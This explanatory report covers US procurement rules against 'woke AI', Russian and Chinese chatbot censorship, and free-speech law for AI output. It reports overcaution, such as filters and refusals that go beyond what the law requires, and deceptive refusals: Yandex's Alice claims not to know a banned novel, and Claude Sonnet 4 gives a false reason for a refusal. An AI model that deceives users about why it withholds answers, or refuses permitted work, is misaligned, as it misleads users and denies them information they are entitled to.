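The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had more trouble drafting its contract clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the first two drafts. The March version named DEI as a forbidden dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own discretionary policies, so a vendor's rule against one-sided content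 could not have stopped a federal employee from getting the sports post. In June GSA removed the DEI reference and the ban on refusals, but replaced "commercial efforts" with a requirement that contractors "ensure" their models followed the principles.

Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that language models give probable answers and can't be guaranteed to be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

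GSA largely gave way in the final clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it had removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most references to the principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any changes that materially increase bias or weaken safety guardrails. GSA also capped what a contractor pays for removing a model at 25 per cent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main supply contracts in November.

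| Document | Rule on neutrality | Names DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of ideological dogmas | Yes |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same | No |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles | Yes |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No viewpoint promoted or disadvantaged by default | No |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure compliance with the principles | No |
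| GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; GSA may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | No |

Testers could still disagree about what counts as "unsolicited ideological content". If an employee asks for a summary of a leaflet for pregnant women and the model writes "pregnant people", a gender-critical tester would count that as ideology nobody requested. Another tester could make the same complaint if the leaflet said "pregnant people" and the model wrote "women".

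Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She feared officials could use it to turn away vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could stretch even the words "accuracy" and "objectivity", but saw less room for political misuse than in the earlier drafts.

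The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for its buyers. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to its own purchases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning". Mark Dalton, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, replied that objectivity is hard to define, for example when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. The Pentagon spends far more on AI than any other agency, and the Brennan Center expected it to have an outsize influence on how the government applies the order.

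The government's best-known clash with an AI vendor so far is poor evidence of how an agency would handle a complaint about gender. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that agencies were told in early 2026, before GSA published its first draft, to stop using Anthropic's models. Trump called the company "woke", but 商傳媒 attributes the dispute to its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Anthropic sued over the blacklisting, and Trump later said that he no longer saw the company as a security threat. The order against "woke AI" creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company challenging it would need other grounds, such as the constitutional limits on government pressure over speech.

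### What a vendor would disclose about a pronoun rule

Suppose a vendor sells the Energy Department an assistant that drafts letters and staff notices, and wants it to use people's stated pronouns. Where the vendor puts that rule determines what it must disclose. The entries below are interpretations of the wording of the memo and the department's clause.

| Where the rule is | OMB minimum | OMB enhanced list, if the agency asks | Energy Department clause |
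|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Yes | On request |
| Guidance for people rating the model's answers | Only if a model card mentions it | Unclear; the list covers training that affects factual accuracy | On request, if it counts as a safety policy |
| Filter that blocks misgendering | Only if a published document mentions it | Yes, as a type of restricted output | On request, if it counts as a safety policy |
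| Instruction added by a reseller | No | Yes | On request |

The minimum documents could leave out the rule. An acceptable use policy covers customers' conduct, so it would rarely mention how the model refers to people. Even the enhanced list might leave out a behavior that the model learned from ratings.

To rely on the order's exception, the vendor would need to put the rule where the people who use the assistant could easily find it. Telling a contracting officer would not be enough. A published behaviour specification might meet the requirement, but a prompt that only the department's lawyers had seen probably would not.

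Disclosure would not settle whether the rule is ideological, because its defenders see it as courtesy and gender-critical people see it as taking a side. A rule to use pronouns that match a person's sex at birth would take the opposite side, so both rules could count as promoting a viewpoint under the Energy Department's clause.

The hardest case is an employee who writes "he" about a transgender colleague and gets back a letter that says "she". Changing the pronoun without being asked, in either direction, is hard to reconcile with a neutral default. The vendor would be safest if the assistant kept whatever pronouns the employee used and avoided pronouns when the employee used none, although the colleague might still feel insulted by the letter.

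The department could also write its own system instructions for the assistant. Vought lists customisable system instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about, and in January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to recognise only two sexes. The "woke AI" order's ban on encoding ideological judgments applies to developers, so it would not clearly stop an agency from telling the assistant to choose pronouns by sex.

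### How supporters and critics read the order

Soon after the signing, hosts of a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication, said supporters saw the order as an overdue check on companies that were pushing their own views on disputed cultural questions. Critics, they said, compared it to the ideological tests that China's government imposes on Chinese AI models.

Supporters can point out that the government, like any customer, may specify what it buys. A federal employee who asks for a summary of the research on puberty blockers should not get advocacy for either side. The disclosure requirements could also help people who don't support the order. For example, a transgender employee could learn whether a vendor had instructed the model to avoid gender identity. In an alert republished on Mondaq, the law firm Crowell & Moring described OMB's memo as a limited set of disclosure duties that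 does not ban any model.

The comparison with China is too strong, because the order leaves vendors free to sell any model to other customers. But the critics are right that the order does not treat opposing ideologies alike. Conservatives object to every concept on its list, and all three examples are mistakes that offended them. Brookings describes this as pressure to become more conservative "under the guise of neutrality". A company that wants federal business can see which complaints the White House takes seriously and may adjust its model further than any contract requires.

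Vague terms add to that pressure, because a vendor can't be sure what an official will count as ideological. A vendor can easily reduce the risk by making the model say less about transgender people, even in answer to simple questions. A model can also become too cautious unintentionally, as Google's did in 2024.

OMB's decision to drop the words "such as DEI" addresses part of the criticism. The Energy Department's clause addresses more of it because its wording protects every viewpoint equally. But whether officials apply the clause equally depends on which test questions they choose and who marks the answers. Under GSA's June draft, the government could have kept its benchmarks secret until it used them against a contractor, according to Pullin and colleagues. Secrecy prevents vendors from training their models to pass the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the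 test is slanted.

### Has the order changed what chatbots write?

The best early evidence suggests that the order had little effect on the main public chatbots. In late 2025 Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, one with 62 questions and one with 16. It asked each question three times, recorded the most common answer and compared the results with those of an earlier study that used the same wording. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama had not become noticeably more conservative. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to choose an answer.

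Grok had moved right on the longer quiz, although the shorter one placed it among "establishment liberals". The procurement order can't explain the best-documented part of that shift, because xAI made its edits in the first half of July 2025 and Trump didn't sign the order until July 23. OpenAI's turn to "intellectual freedom" and Meta's work on Llama 4 also came before the order. The companies may have been responding to the new administration more generally.

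Brookings ran its test before OMB's memo and the agencies' clauses, so the test could not have detected their effects. Later tests still found left-leaning answers. *PoliticsBench*, a March 2026 benchmark, classified seven of eight models as left-leaning. In June, the Washington Post asked six chatbots about disputed political subjects and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder reported the figures below.

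| Model | Left-leaning arguments only (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 |
| Gab, Arya | 50 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 40 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer, according to the Post's article as republished by Jewish World Review. Even Arya, which the conservative platform Gab markets as a Christian alternative, leaned left in half its answers. If the order was meant to produce balanced chatbots for the public, it had not done so by the time of the Post's test. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only about thirty questions, and the Post had no comparable results from before the order, so some of these models could have leaned further left a year earlier.

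Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 per cent of its answers. Google may have trained it this way because of the order, but the embarrassment of February 2024 had already given the company a strong reason to do so.

The order may have had more effect on what companies publish than on what their chatbots write. OpenAI and Anthropic released political-bias tests within four months of the signing, and Vought then put such tests on the list of documents agencies may request. Fortune linked Anthropic's release to the administration's campaign, although Anthropic had begun reporting on bias before the order.

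None of these tests shows whether answers about gender changed. A useful study would send the January 2024 requests about transgender athletes to versions of each model from before and after the contract clauses. It would also need access to the versions that agencies use, because a vendor can satisfy a federal customer by adding a few lines to the system prompt of a government product without changing its public chatbot.

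## Chatbots under laws that restrict LGBTQ speech

Russia's speech laws restrict what a company may tell anyone in the country, and a Moscow court has already fined an American chatbot company under them. By contrast, the US order against "woke AI" covers only the models that federal agencies buy.

In a country that restricts LGBTQ speech, a chatbot might avoid a question about gay or transgender people because the law forbids an answer. The company might also be more cautious than the law requires, since it would rather leave a question unanswered than risk a fine. Or the model may have learned from text published where only one side could speak freely. The user may see the same reply in all three cases. The company can loosen its own filter whenever it likes, but it can't repeal a law, and it would need other material to balance one-sided training text.

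### Russia's ban on "LGBT propaganda"

Russia banned "gay propaganda" aimed at minors in 2013. In December 2022 Vladimir Putin signed amendments that extended the ban to adults and raised the penalties. The amendments also covered "sex change", so material for transgender people is at risk too. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's crackdown on gay propaganda* (2023), judges ruled on five times as many cases in the first part of 2023 as in the previous ten years.

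JURIST's *Apple fined amid latest Russia anti-LGBTQA+ crackdown* explains that the offence includes creating interest in "non-traditional" sexual relationships and spreading a "distorted idea of social equivalence" between them and traditional ones. A chatbot that tells a worried teenager that gay relationships are as good as straight ones has arguably spread that idea. Even a more guarded answer may not be safe. In *Гомофобная правовая политика в России и ее последствия*, a report on Russia's homophobic legal policy, Katsuba (2024) finds the wording so vague that officials can apply it arbitrarily, even to neutral material.

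In 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, which exposed people to criminal charges as well as fines. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Russia* (2026) describes the first criminal case explicitly linked to "LGBT extremism", against three employees of a gay club called Pose. Courts also punish publishers for ordinary writing that a chatbot could produce. Amnesty International USA reports that in April 2026 a court in Saratov fined a news agency 500,000 roubles (about $6,700) for a review of the television series *Heated Rivalry*.

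Character Technologies, an American company, runs Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Urania Institute's *Moscow Court Fines Character.AI 7.5 Million Roubles for “LGBT Propaganda”* relays the Russian news agency Interfax's account of the case, which reached the court in March 2026. The judge found the company guilty of "LGBT propaganda" among minors online and of failing to remove restricted information. The fines totalled 7.5 million roubles, out of a maximum of 9 million under the two articles of law.

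The court did not say which material was illegal or how it had divided the fine between the two offences. The material could have been a model's answer or a character that a user had written. Other chatbot companies therefore know that Russia may fine them but not what they would have to block to avoid a fine, so the easiest response is to block a lot.

A draft Russian law on AI would strengthen that incentive. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that it may take effect on 1 September 2027. Developers would be liable for illegal output if they knew or should have known that their model could produce it, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. A company could hardly claim not to have known that its chatbot might say something favourable about gay people, so its defence would depend on how much it had filtered. The draft would also create a register of "sovereign"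 models, whose training would have to reinforce "traditional values", including "a strong family". Users would be barred from bypassing a model's built-in controls.

### Alice and the summer-camp novel

*Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a gay romance set in a Soviet summer camp, was a bestseller in Russia in 2021 and 2022. The authorities have since been blocking access to many books over alleged "LGBT influence". While the draft AI law was under discussion, T-invariant reported that Alice, the assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, usually declined to discuss the novel, saying it did not "really know enough about it". When asked whether a filter was stopping it, Alice avoided the question and suggested that asking was improper.

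Users who asked about the novel indirectly could get Alice to begin a real answer before something cut it off. This points to a filter on the model's output, because a model trained without any information about the novel could not have begun a real answer. According to T-invariant, the reason for using a filter is that Russia's list of banned subjects changes quickly, and updating a filter is far cheaper than retraining a model.

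The user also gets a false reason. An open refusal would show that the subject is restricted, but a user who believes Alice will think the assistant doesn't know a famous novel. The example covers only one book and one assistant, though, and T-invariant does not say how many times it asked. The example also doesn't show how Alice would answer someone who asked how to come out to their parents.

GigaChat, a chatbot from the Russian bank Sber, also has a filter. *GigaChat Family* (2025), its developers' technical paper, mentions that the version offered to programmers has a "censorship filter" intended to stop "inappropriate content". The paper does not specify whether that includes LGBTQ subjects.

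The best measurements of Russian chatbots are about politicians. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, using up to six languages. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 answers were refusals. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more often than that in Russian, especially about people born in Russia. They also gave identical replies to different questions, which suggests a separate filter, since a model normally words each refusal a little differently.

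The researchers also counted a model as softly censoring if it left out something about a politician that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned, such as harming human rights or advancing one of the United Nations' development goals. One of those goals is gender equality, but the main results combine all the goals. The study shows that Russian chatbots are unusually restrictive about politics, but it has no separate finding on gender or LGBTQ people.

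Some of these restrictions go beyond what Russian officials want. In May 2024 the head of the presidential human rights council, Valery Fadeyev, complained that Alice and a rival assistant would not discuss the legal status of occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. He said that ChatGPT did answer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Former president Dmitry Medvedev was angry that Yandex's chatbot had become evasive about the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* quotes him as saying that this gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as "foreign agents".

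No law required the chatbot to withhold a distance on a map. The company, or whoever set its filter, had chosen to avoid anything related to the war. On LGBTQ subjects, it is harder to separate legal requirements from the company's own caution, because the ban is so broad that even a very cautious filter may be close to what a court would demand.

Companies can be over-cautious even when no government threatens them. Noels and colleagues found that Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused more than any other Western model, most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries. American law does not forbid chatbots from describing American politicians, so these refusals were Google's choice.

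### China's rules and 145 political questions

Since the summer of 2023, China's rules for generative AI have required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidden content that incites subversion, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The internet regulator audits models and can punish firms that break the rules.

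*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) lists these duties, none of which mentions sexuality or gender identity. The rules do forbid obscenity, as Noels and colleagues note, and a cautious company could apply that ban to a gay love story. That would be the company's decision unless a regulator had asked for it.

To find out how far such rules affect answers, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from the United States, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

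Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models.

The researchers then tried to separate the law's effect from other causes. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If censored training text explained everything, the Chinese models should have behaved much like the American ones when asked in English. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if the Chinese firms were simply less skilled or had different customers. ChatGLM,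 the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect in August 2023, also refused the least.

Together, these comparisons make government pressure the most plausible main cause. They don't prove it, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, because nobody can observe the same model with and without the rules. ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness.

Pan and Xu's article reports no results on gender or LGBTQ subjects, so it can't show whether Chinese chatbots restrict them. The paired posts and the Wikipedia exercise described earlier do cover LGBTQ subjects, and they don't suggest restrictions comparable to the political refusals. DeepSeek reversed posts on LGBT subjects no more often than GPT-4o did, and LGBTQ pages were not among the categories it refused most.

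*R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, separates "global" censorship, where R1 and its foreign competitors all refuse, from "local" censorship, where only R1 refuses. Neither of those two tests appears to show local censorship of LGBTQ subjects. But researchers who connect through an API may miss restrictions in the consumer apps. In manual checks, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Asking Chinese apps everyday questions, in Chinese, about being gay or transgender would be much more informative.

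### When the law shapes the training text

A country's speech law can also affect models made elsewhere. People in Russia cannot safely publish favourable writing about gay life, so a developer who collects Russian web pages will mostly collect the state's view. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European model, attributes this one-sidedness to "legal suppression of the alternatives" rather than a consensus in Russian society. The developers filter Russian text by topic so that their model doesn't learn anti-LGBT hate speech from it.

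If a developer skipped that step and a Russian speaker in Riga asked the model whether it is normal to be gay, the model might well repeat the Kremlin's line. This could happen even though no Russian law applied to the developer or the user and nobody at the company wanted that answer. The TildeOpen team describes this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens. Filtering can also remove too much. If it removes most Russian text on the subject, much as Google's word list removed ordinary writing about gay people from C4, the model will have little material to draw on when answering that user.

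Evidence of the same effect is firmer for Chinese politics. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. They did not do so when prompted in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. Since the models were the same, the difference probably came from their training text.

### A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

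American companies have often avoided these laws because they don't offer their chatbots in the countries that have them, or because governments there block the chatbots. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. T-invariant reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are unavailable from Russian internet addresses, though many Russians reach them through virtual private networks.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was working with the AI company G42 on a model for the UAE's government. The model would be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the model would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would further train an existing model, because building one from scratch for each country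 would cost too much.

The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits something. As a hypothetical example of such an adjustment, Albergotti writes that a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ content might get a message saying that the request violates local law.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) stated that national versions of ChatGPT may differ in language and tone but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, it must disclose in each affected response what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

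Under these promises, ChatGPT could openly refuse a question about gay rights but could not redirect the user. It could say that it had left out part of an answer because of local law, but not quietly write that homosexuality is an illness because a government preferred that. If OpenAI keeps these promises, this is a real improvement on Alice's pretended ignorance.

The promises apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it is unclear whether they would protect an Emirati civil servant using the government's version. Only the company's "red lines" apply to every deployment. They forbid using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion", but OpenAI does not say whether a ban on discussing gay people would count as exclusion.

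The hypothetical notice also goes further than the hypothetical law, because a ban on promoting something does not necessarily ban asking about it. A company that blocked every question about gay rights would be adding its own restrictions to those in the law, while telling users that the law was responsible. The notice might also frighten some users, since they would read that they had just typed something illegal into a service that may keep a record.

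### Flyers about other countries, requested from Australia

A restrictive law might even affect users outside its jurisdiction. The Oversight Board tested this for political criticism in March 2026 and published the study that July. It asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The requests were in English and went from an Australian internet address mostly to computers in the United States, so none of the five restrictive countries' laws applied to the user.

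The overall gap mentioned earlier, 34 per cent refused for the restrictive countries against 14 for the permissive ones, hides large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places (per cent) | Refused, restrictive countries (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
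| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

Each percentage comes from about 200 requests, so gaps this large can't be due to chance. The board had switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the refusals came from the models themselves or from something their developers had built in.

The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it could not create one about him "or any other political leader". It then wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the user was in Australia.

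The board could not identify the cause. It suggests that weak associations in the training text may explain some of the differences, and that later training probably explains the more consistent ones. A legal duty is the least likely explanation for the American models, because Thai courts had no jurisdiction over a flyer requested from Australia. A company-wide policy doesn't explain Google's results well, since Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent. Caution about users' safety could explain part of the pattern. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries.

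Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The two Claude models were the most reluctant to criticise its leaders. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive, since learning only which countries punish criticism would not explain how they treat Taiwan.

None of the board's prompts concerned LGBTQ people, so the study doesn't show that Russia's propaganda law affects what an Australian can get a chatbot to write about gay life. The closest evidence is the high refusal rate that Zahraei and colleagues found for survey questions about homosexuality. But they asked only about countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and without the same questions about countries such as Chile or Japan, it's unclear whether the country or the subject led to the refusals.

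The board's method would be easy to adapt. A tester in Australia could ask for a favourable review of *Heated Rivalry* for a news site in Saratov, then for one in Santiago. A review does not criticise a government, so the result would not just repeat the board's finding. The tester would also need to request reviews of a series with no gay characters for both cities, to check whether the model refuses requests involving Russia in general. If it repeatedly refused only the *Heated Rivalry* review for Saratov, that would be good evidence that the effect of Russia's law had spread beyond Russia. Sending the same requests in Russian could help show whether the model had learned this pattern from Russian text.

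## Who should decide the defaults

In most democracies, no law tells a chatbot company how to answer a disputed question about gender, so developers currently choose the default. Governments, users, the wider public, affected communities and human-rights bodies also have claims to a say. The claims are easier to compare when each is used to decide the answer to the same request.

If an adult with a new account asks a chatbot, "Is a transgender woman a woman?", it can answer yes, answer no, or explain that it depends on whether "woman" refers to gender identity or to sex. None of these answers will satisfy everyone, and the same is true of answers to "What is a woman?"

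### Developers as speakers and as manufacturers

xAI has made the boldest claim for developers. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a state law against algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. It says Colorado would force it to alter training data and system prompts to fit the state's views on fairness and race. In the complaint, quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), xAI calls the law an effort to embed the state's "preferred views" in AI systems. If xAI is right, it may decide what Grok says about transgender women much as a newspaper decides its editorial line.

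Developers can also claim authority because they are responsible for the product, and a company that has to answer for what its chatbot writes will reasonably want to control it. Tanya Goodin, who runs the advisory firm EthicAI, argues in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that developers are responsible because they design the chatbot, build it and choose its training data. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

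Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, told the magazine that users' prompts influence the output too heavily for an engineer to be liable. That argument is fair when a user spends an hour coaxing a model into saying something vile, but it is much weaker for the request above, which doesn't steer the chatbot towards any answer.

The main objection to leaving the choice with developers is their reach. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, warns that without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules". A chatbot's users see only its own answer, without the rival papers that a newspaper's readers can see on the same stand. OpenAI concedes part of this in *Collective alignment* (2025), writing that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

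Developers can reply that a user who dislikes Grok's answer can open Claude, and that companies publish their rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the specification as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. But published rules help only with the cases they cover, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules on neutrality settle this request, so each company still has to tell its raters which drafts to reward.

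### Elected governments

Unlike a government, the staff who write a chatbot's behaviour specification can't be voted out. In July 2025, after Grok had insulted Polish politicians, Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, gave a reason for letting governments act. "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," he said, as Index on Censorship reported. If he is right, a parliament could regulate a chatbot's answers like any other feature of a product.

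The American free-speech group FIRE objects that this would give governments too much control. FIRE warned a court in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government will have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people if the Constitution does not protect AI output. For example, a later president could reverse Trump's order that federal agencies recognise only two sexes. A chatbot under government control would then change its answer to the request about transgender women after an election, even though no one had produced new arguments or evidence.

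Supporters of regulation can reply that a government doesn't have to choose the answer itself. It could, for example, require companies to disclose their rules but let them choose the definition. In the United States, how much the government may do depends partly on which power it uses.

| Power | What the government does | What could happen to the answer | Main constitutional limit |
|---|---|---|---|
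| Buying | Sets terms for the chatbots its own staff use | Agencies get a neutral default, or one official definition | It can't freely use a contract to control what the company says to other customers |
| Regulating | Passes a law covering every company | The law requires or forbids "yes" | Very strict review, if the answer is protected speech |
| Coercing | Threatens to use some other legal power unless answers change | The company changes the default to avoid trouble | The government can't suppress indirectly what it may not suppress directly |

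The federal order against "woke AI" falls in the first row, which is why it could go further than a general law on chatbots probably could.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

American courts judge a speech law partly by whether it depends on what people say. As Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain, a law aimed at particular content faces "strict scrutiny", which means the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law that applies regardless of content has to meet a lower standard. The Supreme Court regards discrimination between viewpoints as the worst kind of content rule. A law that made every chatbot answer "yes", or every chatbot answer "no", would therefore be very hard to defend.

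All this assumes that a chatbot's answer is speech, which courts have not settled. The closest they have come is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out how odd it is that the company could defend a right to receive something the court would not yet call speech. The parties later settled, so the ruling does not bind anyone else.

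Scholars who oppose full protection, including Peter Salib, argue that no human being intends the words a model produces. Nobody at the company wrote "yes" to this user or knew the user had asked. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reply that AI is a tool that makes it easier to speak, like a camera or a printing press. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology told the *Garcia* court that people who picture a chatbot as a talking robot overlook the choices its makers and users made. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) compares the alarm over chatbots to earlier panics about new media. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, takes the slightly narrower position that many outputs are protected speech.

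The argument from the user's right to receive information looks the most secure for the request about transgender women, because it works even if the answer has no human author. It would stop a state from banning either answer, but it gives a developer no special authority to choose between them, since the right belongs to the reader.

The developer's claim to set the defaults rests largely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks could remove or demote posts, after complaints of bias against conservatives. The court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that compiling and arranging other people's posts is expressive, and that a state may not interfere just to get the balance of views it prefers. If judges extend this reasoning to chatbots, a state could not order ChatGPT to give both meanings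 of "woman" for the sake of balance.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result but questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice at all when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it work out which ones those are. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes this passage, and Conway drew on it in *Garcia*.

Under Barrett's reasoning, a developer that writes "explain both meanings" into its specification has a stronger claim to protection than one whose model learned an answer from its training text. The procurement order, by contrast, restricts the judgments that developers encode intentionally. A company that leaves the answer to the training text might therefore find it easier to satisfy a federal buyer but harder to resist a state law.

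xAI also cites *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples. By the same logic, no state could compel a developer to have its model call a transgender woman a woman, or a man. Whether a model's answer resembles a designer's website closely enough is again the unsettled point.

The Colorado case may not settle the question. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, but it argues that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A ruling on that ground would leave the federal government freer to regulate chatbots' answers than a ruling for xAI on free speech. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), a federal court has paused enforcement, and a bill would remove the required bias audits and delay the law until January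 2027.

First Amendment protection would not make companies immune from every lawsuit. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that it doesn't cover defamation, incitement or true threats. A developer could be sued if its chatbot falsely accused a named transgender woman of a crime, but a general statement about whether transgender women are women fits none of these exceptions.

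### Missouri's demand over answers about Trump

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to order the five most recent presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts that he threatened the companies with a claim of deceptive business practices, on the grounds that they present their chatbots as sources of fact. He also demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response", which could cover nearly everything a company has written about training a model.

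Bailey's argument is partly reasonable. A company that advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party would be misleading its customers. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and he gave no sign that he had found such an instruction.

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that the relevant precedent is *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. The regulator had power over insurers, just as Bailey has power to enforce consumer law. Lakier argues that officials may not use such power to threaten private companies into suppressing speech that the government couldn't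 suppress itself.

An attorney general could send almost the same letter about gender. One who believes that sex decides the matter could claim that a chatbot deceives consumers by answering "yes", and one in another state who disagrees could claim the same about "no". Both threats would probably be unlawful under *Vullo* if courts treat the answers as speech.

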